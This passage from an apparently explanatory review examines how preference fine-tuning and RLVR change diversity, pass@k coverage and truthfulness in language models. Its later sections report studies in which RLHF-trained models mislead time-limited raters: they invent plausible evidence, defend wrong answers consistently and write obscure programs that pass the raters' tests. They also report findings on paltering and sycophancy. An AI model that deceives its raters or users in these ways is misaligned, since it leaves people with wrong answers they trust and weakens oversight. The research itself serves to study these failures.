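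A model would score about 0.75 if half its programs were valid and no two valid ones did the same thing. A more repetitive model, whose programs were valid 90 per cent of the time but whose pairs of valid programs did the same thing in a fifth of cases, would score higher, at about 0.83. Oddly, the formula counts a valid program paired with a broken one as different, so a model that wrote the same valid program half the time and broken ones otherwise would still score about 0.5.

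The other part of the study used 100 creative writing prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. A pair's score was the product of the two qualities and one minus the similarity. Two mediocre stories with qualities of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20, while two good ones with qualities of 0.9 score 0.32 even though their similarity is 0.6.

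Shypula and colleagues applied these measures to models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families after each stage of training. The table gives the change from the SFT model, in standard deviations. "RL" marks models that also went through reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Programs, DPO | Programs, RL | Stories, DPO | Stories, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (for programs, the share that are valid) | 0.51 | 3.19 | 1.52 | 5.79 |
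| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.61 | −4.67 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.96 | 2.76 |

Variety fell when measured without regard to quality, but effective diversity rose. Among valid programs, those from models trained with DPO or RL were more repetitive than those from SFT models, by 1.31 standard deviations. The DPO and RL models still had higher effective diversity because many more of their programs were valid.

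The programs provide some of the cleanest evidence about the lower tail, because they were judged by running them and the SFT models are separate. But DPO's gains in validity and effective diversity on programs, the two smallest effects in the table, were not statistically significant. The large gains from RL all come from Tülu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning stage rewards correct answers to checkable tasks instead of human preferences. For stories, the gains from DPO alone were large and significant, but a model judged the stories.

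The study also provides little evidence about the best answers. A program only has to run to count as valid, so the measure does not distinguish an ingenious program from a trivial one.

The amount of variety that preference fine-tuning removes also depends on how much remains after SFT. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training and measured how much its answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The version that reasons before answering lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety during SFT and another 4 percentage points during DPO. The version that answers directly, which had more varied SFT data, had lost 38 per cent by the end of SFT and lost another 23 points during DPO.

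For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the variety lost in training was among correct answers. The share was 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, so training had mostly made correct answers more alike. It was less than 10 per cent on a set of Python problems, where training had mostly removed mistakes. These figures cover all training after the base model, so they don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

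### Do the best answers survive?

Olmo 3's stories improved greatly on average but became more alike. The effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both finished models. GPT-4.1 mini chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Olmo models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on other tasks kept nearly all the variety, but won only about half their comparisons.

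Comparing randomly chosen stories can miss a decline in the very best ones, even when the finished models win 97 per cent of the time. The base model still won up to 3 per cent of the comparisons. If all of those wins came from the best 5 per cent of its stories, those stories beat the finished models' stories up to 60 per cent of the time.

A model judge may also favour predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests this on 1,389 stories written by two families of models at the base, SFT and DPO stages and, for one family, a further final stage. Training after the base stage made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. A judge's own fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to explain much of Olmo's win rate, although a preference for predictable text acquired in pretraining still could.

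Touvron and colleagues looked at the upper tail more directly. They drew up to 100 answers per prompt from an SFT model and an RLHF model at various temperatures, and recorded the highest reward score each time. The temperature that produced the highest scores rose after RLHF, to between 1.2 and 1.3 for 10 to 100 answers. This suggests that RLHF concentrates the model's answers, so finding the highest-scoring ones takes more randomness. The best of 100 answers typically falls above the 99th percentile, so the result concerns the extreme top of the distribution. Because a reward model scored the answers, people might not consider the highest-scoring ones the best.

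West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran poetry contests between models, reasoning that we usually judge art by its best examples. They had three 70-billion-parameter models (the Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's fine-tuned version and Tülu 3) write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest had 15 poems, five from each model, and online workers compared pairs of them for originality, pleasantness or overall preference.

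| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If every poem were equally likely to win, a given model would have about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. The preference results are less clear, because one win out of four is close to what luck would produce. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference, yet one of them came first. This fits a model whose poems vary widely in quality, so that people dislike the typical one but the best can compete.

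Each contest had only 60 comparisons, so each poem appeared in about eight, and five poems are too few to measure a model's best 5 per cent. The human test also had no SFT-only model, so it can't show which stage of training made the poems less original.

Another of West and Potts's tests compared the models after each training stage. The models played hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew their probabilities and always searched the likeliest hiding place. Their winning percentage minus their losing percentage was 51 for the base model, 6 after SFT and −30 after DPO. Both stages made the model more predictable, but the test didn't measure writing quality.

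### Why original answers may become rare

In the poetry contests, preference was almost unrelated to originality, with an average rank correlation of −0.08, but had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness. Training on preferences would therefore favour pleasant poems even if the reward model predicted people's choices perfectly.

Raters may also favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers to which the base model gives a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. The effect on ideal RLHF follows from its exact solution. If the reward is an answer's quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the trained model becomes

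$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta$, training squares the odds between two equally good answers. If a model uses one metaphor 80 per cent of the time and an equally good one 20 per cent, training changes the split to about 94 and 6 per cent. An unusual answer can still win if its quality outweighs the bonus for familiarity. The same paper notes that some models are more varied than the human data they are meant to match, so this narrowing is not inevitable.

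Finished models often repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82.

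Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will look alike even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained, but neither study collected human answers for comparison.

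Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but there were also many rarer images, such as a glacier, a calligrapher and a pickpocket. Most of the rarest came from five models that often listed several metaphors at once. The models could still produce these rarer metaphors, and changing the prompt alone made their answers more varied. Neither study followed models from SFT through preference fine-tuning or measured the quality of the best answers, so they don't show whether preference fine-tuning removes excellent answers.

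Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers. Reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. People may often disagree in this way about original writing, since West and Potts's results suggest that opinions of the base model's poems varied widely. If a reward model doesn't score excellent unusual answers above other unusual ones, training on its scores does little to preserve the excellent ones.

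Increasing variety when a model answers does not necessarily restore good unusual answers. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) compares how several methods of increasing variety affect the quality of a model's more novel answers. Averaged over four models and four benchmarks, most methods made these answers more novel but lowered their quality. Only min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are improbable relative to the most likely one, improved their quality, and it made them less novel.

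## On tasks with checkable answers, does training add reliability or new solutions?

When a program can check a model's answers, training mainly makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers disagree about whether training also lets the model solve problems it never could before.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not from preference fine-tuning. RLVR resembles RLHF but replaces the reward model with a correctness check, so findings about how training shifts probability among a model's possible answers should apply to both. Findings about which answers become more likely may not transfer, since a reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one because it is better written. RLVR developers also tend to use little or no KL penalty, which lets their models move further from the starting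 point.

### The dispute over pass@k

In April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but with more attempts (pass@k) the original models caught up within tens or hundreds and usually pulled ahead. The maths models were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

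One training run shows when the losses appear. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on 500 from MATH, an easier benchmark. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
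| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, so the model was increasingly learning the problems it trained on. RLVR doesn't always reduce coverage. When the team compared six RLVR algorithms on the same test problems, all six finished within about two points of the original model at pass@256, and three finished slightly above it.

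Success rates on individual problems moved towards the extremes. After RLVR, there were more Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly every time, more that it never solved, and fewer that it solved 10 or 20 per cent of the time. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

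This trade-off benefits someone who asks only once. They lose little when the success rate on one problem drops from 10 to 0 per cent, and gain a lot when the rate on another rises from 60 to 100 per cent. The loss matters more to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check them all, or who wants to train the model further.

A narrower spread of outputs explains only part of the lost coverage. When the team matched the two models' entropy, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that a heavier penalty did not preserve variety in summaries.

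*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to sampling as the cause, since RLVR cannot reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries and training samples eight answers, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that any of them is right.

These rarely solved problems are also where coverage disappears, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). In the paper's simplified model, a problem has one common but wrong approach and one rare but correct approach, and training can settle on the wrong approach before it samples the correct one. In the paper's maths experiments, keeping the trained model close to its original behaviour on rarely solved problems reduced the loss of coverage.

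### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can come partly from luck when the answers are short numbers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts are correct. A model that guesses right once in a thousand tries gets substantial credit under pass@1024 but none under Cover@0.1.

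Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does this for Qwen2.5-32B and an RLVR version of it on five maths benchmarks. The original model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its pass@k. The RLVR version still scored well when several checks all had to approve the reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model ran the checks, so some results may be wrong.

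Guessing cannot explain the whole effect, because the original models also catch up in programming, where a solution must pass every test and a guess almost never will. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also reports a manual check of the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On a set of school maths problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The samples are small, but they show that the original model's rare correct answers often came from sound reasoning.

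### Longer training and larger models

ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that reinforcement learning does let a model solve new problems if training continues long enough. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies RLVR to a trillion-parameter model, gives some support to both sides. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this to mean that training first brings out abilities left dormant by pretraining, then makes the model use them more consistently.

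*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues the opposite, that RLVR finds essentially no new solutions. Training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. That drop is one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence on its own.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It finds that RLVR barely changes a model's internal representations, and that the model therefore improves mostly on easy problems. Learning from hard problems can extend the range of problems the model solves, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easier ones. In subjects that the training covers heavily, this forgetting hides the gain. In other subjects, the model forgets less and pass@k can rise.

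The Qwen2.5-7B run partly fits this account. Pass@256 fell throughout on problems from the training collection, but on MATH it rose by one point before falling. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### DPO on checked attempts

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests preference fine-tuning more directly. The team trained models to solve problems with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The model translates a question into such statements, runs Z3, repairs any mistakes in the translation, then answers. For SFT, the team used successful attempts by another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash. They then used DPO to favour those attempts over failed ones and over correct answers with weak logical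 support. They used automatic checks rather than human judgment to decide which attempt was better.

The next table compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after both stages, on 180 problems it had not trained on. The figures are percentages.

| Attempts | Original pass@k | Trained pass@k | Original pass^k | Trained pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7 | 86.9 | 65.7 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 | 74.3 |
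| 16 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 13.9 | 57.2 |

Training raised pass@4 by 10.1 points and pass^4 by 34.8 points. Most of this difference comes from how the two metrics are calculated, because the model was already right more than half the time before training. If every problem had the same success rate, raising that rate from 65.7 to 86.9 per cent would add 38 points to pass^4 and only about one point to pass@4.

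The original model got all 16 attempts right on 13.9 per cent of problems and all 16 wrong on 8.9 per cent. If its attempts had been independent, with a 65.7 per cent chance of success on every problem, it would have got all 16 right on about 0.1 per cent of problems and almost never got all 16 wrong. Some problems were therefore reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard.

After training, the model got all 16 attempts right on 57.2 per cent of problems. The share of problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers fell from 77.2 to 39.5 per cent, so training mostly made the model reliable on problems it had solved inconsistently. Training also cut the number of problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts from 16 to 6 (3.3 per cent of the total).

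A larger test, with four attempts at each of 7,254 problems, gave a similar result. The original model solved 2,379 of the problems on one to three attempts, and the trained model solved 86.7 per cent of those on all four. The trained model also solved 95.8 per cent of the 215 problems that the original never solved at least once. The 95.8 per cent figure overstates the number of new solutions, because a model that solves a problem half the time will still fail all four attempts about 6 per cent of the time.

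SFT produced most of the improvement. In the larger test, pass^4 was 64.1 per cent for the original 4-billion-parameter model, 89.2 after SFT and 91.7 after DPO. Ganguly and colleagues checked whether the gain from DPO depended on comparisons by training another version with extra SFT in place of DPO, using the same amount of computation. They tested both versions on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks.

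| Training | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |

The extra SFT matched DPO on pass^4, so at this size, learning from comparisons made the model no more consistent than further imitation did. DPO was slightly ahead on average accuracy and pass@4, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

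DPO may matter more for a model that is already strong. In the 27-billion-parameter family, SFT raised the failure rate on single attempts from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, and DPO then lowered it to 0.5 per cent. There was no SFT run with equal computation at this size, so the gain could have come from the additional training.

### Paraphrases and stronger teachers

Repeated attempts at one prompt do not show whether a model can solve the same problem when it is worded differently. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems, with 16 attempts per paraphrase. A paraphrase counted as solved if any of the 16 attempts was right, a lenient standard. The table gives the percentage of problems for which a model solved all three paraphrases.

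| Model family | Base model | Li and colleagues' SFT model | Developer's final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | 58 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 65 | 87 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 5 | 21 | 20 |

Neither developer started from the SFT models, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning or preference fine-tuning on them. The final Qwen models were distilled from larger Qwen models. According to Li and colleagues, the small models first imitated the larger models' answers, then wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger models' token probabilities. The jump from 58 to 84 per cent is therefore evidence that learning from a strong teacher model helps.

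DeepSeek trained the final DeepSeekMath model with RLVR, but started from its own SFT model. The nearly equal results of 21 and 20 per cent therefore come from two separately trained models. Measuring what RLVR added would require testing DeepSeek's SFT model too, which the study did not do.

Distillation also let the model solve new problems. On the 60 hardest problems, all from recent AIME competitions, Qwen3-4B's base model solved 47 per cent in at least one of 224 attempts, some of them on paraphrases, translations or versions with different numbers. The SFT model, which had learned from another model's worked solutions, solved 77 per cent, and Qwen's final model solved 90 per cent. The base model had already solved all 40 easier problems, so training could only make success on them more frequent.

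*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would hardly ever sample, whereas RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the model samples itself.

### Training only on wrong answers

If training works by removing bad outputs, a model should improve even when it learns only from its mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this by splitting RLVR into two parts. They trained one version of a model only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. Both versions trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B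 on MATH's test problems and on 40 problems from the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AMC pass@1 | AMC pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced nearly all the improvement in pass@1 without reducing coverage, while training on correct answers alone reduced coverage by 5.7 points on MATH and 7.5 on the AMC problems.

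The reason lies in where the probability goes. A model gives each possible next token a raw score $z$, then converts the scores into probabilities $\pi$. When training penalises a token $y$ from a wrong answer, the scores change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_y\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

Rewarding a token from a correct answer raises that token's score and lowers the score of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer.

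Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 50 per cent and three acceptable tokens 30, 10 and 10 per cent. One large training step that penalises the wrong token changes these to about 41, 37, 11 and 11 per cent. A step of the same size that rewards the 30 per cent token changes them to about 43, 37, 9.8 and 9.8 per cent. Both steps raise the leading acceptable token to about 37 per cent, but the reward lowers the probability of the other two acceptable tokens, while the penalty raises it.

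Penalties have two further advantages. They mostly preserve the model's ordinary grammar when it appears in a wrong answer, because the factor $1-\pi_y$ makes the change small when the model is very sure of a token. They also stop changing the model once it no longer makes the mistake, while rewards for correct answers continue to concentrate probability on those answers.

The penalty still reduces variety slightly. In the example, the odds of the leading acceptable token over each of the others rise from 3 to about 3.3, the same drift towards likely tokens that *Beyond the Sampled Token* describes. But Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers only kept entropy on test problems close to the original model's, while training on correct answers only made it fall quickly.

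The version that learned only from wrong answers kept its variety, but during training it got all eight attempts right on a smaller share of problems than the other versions did. A user who needs consistent success may therefore do better with a model trained with some reward for correct answers. Training only on wrong answers for hundreds of steps also made performance decline. Giving correct answers one-tenth the weight of wrong ones avoided this decline, and the resulting model scored 76.6 per cent at pass@1 and 96.7 per cent at pass@256 on MATH.

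Penalising wrong answers can work on its own only if the model's likely alternatives are better than its mistakes. The experiments used Qwen models, which are already strong at maths. One of them, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering, but the team trained and tested it with that mode turned off. Learning from wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent that the original model scores with the mode turned on. Much of the improvement thus came from an ability the model already had. In a weaker model, the probability taken from one wrong answer could go to another.

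Preference fine-tuning also uses bad answers, since every comparison includes a rejected answer. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, training on correct answers alone barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Models whose training included wrong answers were much better at identifying them, and near-misses had the greatest influence. This is a reason to expect comparisons to remove errors that imitation leaves behind, although extra SFT did just as well as DPO on pass^4 in the Sequent-Prover test.

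RLHF also penalises some good answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often subtract a batch's average score from each answer's reward. If four good answers score 9, 8, 7 and 6, the last two get negative rewards, and training makes them less likely. With verifiable rewards, the sign of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so a correct answer is not penalised just because others in the batch are better.

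## Do answers that people rate higher contain fewer errors?

Answers that people rate higher contain fewer errors if the raters can spot errors in the time they have. If they can't, preference fine-tuning can raise a model's ratings without making it more accurate.

Human raters usually have a few minutes and no answer key, whereas a program that checks maths answers can compare them with a known solution. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to skip tasks beyond their expertise, but to save money they had only one person judge most comparisons. They prioritised helpfulness during training, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

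People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or agreeable. *A Long Way to Go* had already shown how heavily RLHF can rely on length. Longer answers tend to be only slightly more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that the error rate was 0.32 percentage points lower for each additional 100 characters. At that rate, an answer of typical length would have to more than double in length for its chance of being wrong to fall by 3 points.

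The ideal RLHF formula shows how such cues affect errors. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's answers are right, 20 per cent contain an error that raters notice, and 10 per cent contain one that they miss. Answers with a noticed error score $2\beta$ points lower than right answers. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer before and after training, under two assumptions about how answers with missed errors score.

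| Kind of answer | Before | After, if hidden errors score the same as right answers | After, if hidden errors score $\beta$ points higher than right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Wrong, error hidden | 10 | 12 | 27 |
| Wrong, error noticed | 20 | 3 | 3 |

If raters simply miss the hidden errors, training still halves the total error rate, from 30 to 15 per cent. Accuracy stops improving only when wrong answers look better to raters than right ones, for example because they sound more confident. In that case, training cuts the share of answers that raters would reject from 20 to 3 per cent, but the model is wrong as often as before.

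### Raters with three to ten minutes

Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tasks with known answers. In the reading comprehension task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between the right answer to a question and the most popular wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

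They used PPO to train SFT models of about 7 billion parameters, with three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task. One had learned from judgements that people made, without a time limit, of arguments about such questions. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward correlated with their verdicts almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

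The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers. They had three minutes per answer, enough to read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage. The team also hired 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

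| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate (per cent) | Wrong answers that raters accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Raters did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, although the study counted "not sure" as a rejection. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase is not due to a change in which questions the model failed.

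We can estimate roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each additional accepted answer raises the approval rate, and it also raises the raters' error rate if the answer is wrong or lowers it by the same amount if the answer is right. If the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, the increase in accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is therefore half the sum of the changes in the approval rate and the error rate.

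For programming, the share of programs that were wrong but accepted by raters rose by 14.35 points, which accounts for the whole gain in approval. With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point gain. With the task-specific reward model, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while accepted right answers fell by 4.8 points.

Raters used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the reward, which means a few gullible people did not cause it either.

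The raters' comments help explain what changed. Both reading models made up evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes nonsense, while the trained model's included plausible statistics. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. When the trained model chose the wrong option, it defended that option throughout.

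The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

The programming result is the least surprising of the three, because the model was rewarded for passing easy tests and raters mostly wrote easy tests. The training also did not involve learning from comparisons. The reading result with the general reward model is closest to ordinary preference fine-tuning, though the model was small and raters had little time. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more capable raters would have been misled less often.

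### Wrong answers that leave the rated tail

In the test with the general reward model, raters rejected 53 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 30 afterwards. Counting only rejected answers as failures would therefore give a 44 per cent drop in failures, although all of these answers were wrong. The corresponding drop is 41 per cent for the task-specific reward model and 26 per cent for programming.

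If fewer of a model's answers get low ratings, the model may be making fewer errors, or its errors may be harder to see. Repeating the evaluation with the same kind of rater would not show which. Someone with more time or information than the raters who supplied the training data has to check the answers.

Checking each statement for accuracy may not be enough either, because an answer can mislead by what it leaves out. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied people who made choices after talking to an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, paltering (saying things that are true but selected to mislead) harmed the quality of their choices nearly twice as much as before and became more harmful than unverified claims, but vague wording became less misleading.

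### Conflicting results on truthfulness

Studies that use the TruthfulQA benchmark have produced conflicting results about whether fine-tuning helps. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the benchmark from 817 questions, in 38 categories, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent truthfully, while people answered 94 per cent truthfully.

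Ouyang and colleagues report that their RLHF models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though elsewhere they call the gains small but significant. Their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 50.18 per cent before fine-tuning to 64.14 per cent in the chat version.

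*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that models made more errors after training on human preferences. Four models went through SFT and then either PPO or DPO, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Touvron and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion | Pythia, 1.4 to 6.9 billion, and Llama, 7 billion |
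| Task | Write an answer | Write an answer | Choose from four or five options |
| SFT data | Mostly answers by hired labellers | Mostly answers by hired annotators | Preferred answers from a public set of comparisons |
| Change in truthfulness | Up, except in the smallest model | Up 14 points | Down 25 per cent |

The format of the task matters because a model that writes its own answer can avoid saying anything false by saying little. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for made-up facts, points out this weakness in TruthfulQA. Counting only answers that are both truthful and informative, as Ouyang and Touvron and colleagues did, largely removes the advantage of saying little. A model gains nothing from caution on a multiple-choice test, but the test doesn't show whether the model would have volunteered the false answer in conversation.

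The 25 per cent fall is also smaller than it sounds if it is relative, as the size of the models suggests. Accuracy could have dropped from 28 to 21 per cent, for example, when guessing among four or five options gives 20 to 25 per cent. Li and colleagues write in their chart caption that truthfulness "slightly decreases". Small models that start close to chance have little accuracy to lose, and a change in how they pick between lettered options could be mistaken for a change in knowledge.

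The training data may matter most. Li and colleagues used about 100,000 comparisons of answers written by language models, taken from Anthropic's public dataset. For SFT, they trained on the preferred answer in each pair, which only had to be better than the rejected one. An automatic detector rated 5.7 per cent of the preferred answers as highly toxic, against 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones. Preferred answers can likewise contain falsehoods.

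SFT accounted for most of the fall in truthfulness, so the result mainly shows the effect of imitating those answers. The improvements in InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues' name for their models) and Llama 2 also include the effect of SFT, because both are measured against a pretrained model. None of the three results shows that learning from preference comparisons makes a model much more or much less truthful.

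Ouyang and colleagues' other test gives clearer evidence in favour of ratings. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, their models' answers contained invented information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters can check such answers against the prompt, so one would expect ratings to reduce errors on these tasks. But labellers also counted the inventions, so the figures leave out any they missed.

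### Agreement with the user

A wrong answer can also look good because it agrees with what the user believes. Researchers call this sycophancy. Anyone who shares the user's mistake will think the answer is correct, and others may find it kinder.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when ideal RLHF makes this more common. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the rest. The probability of agreeing then changes by

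$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

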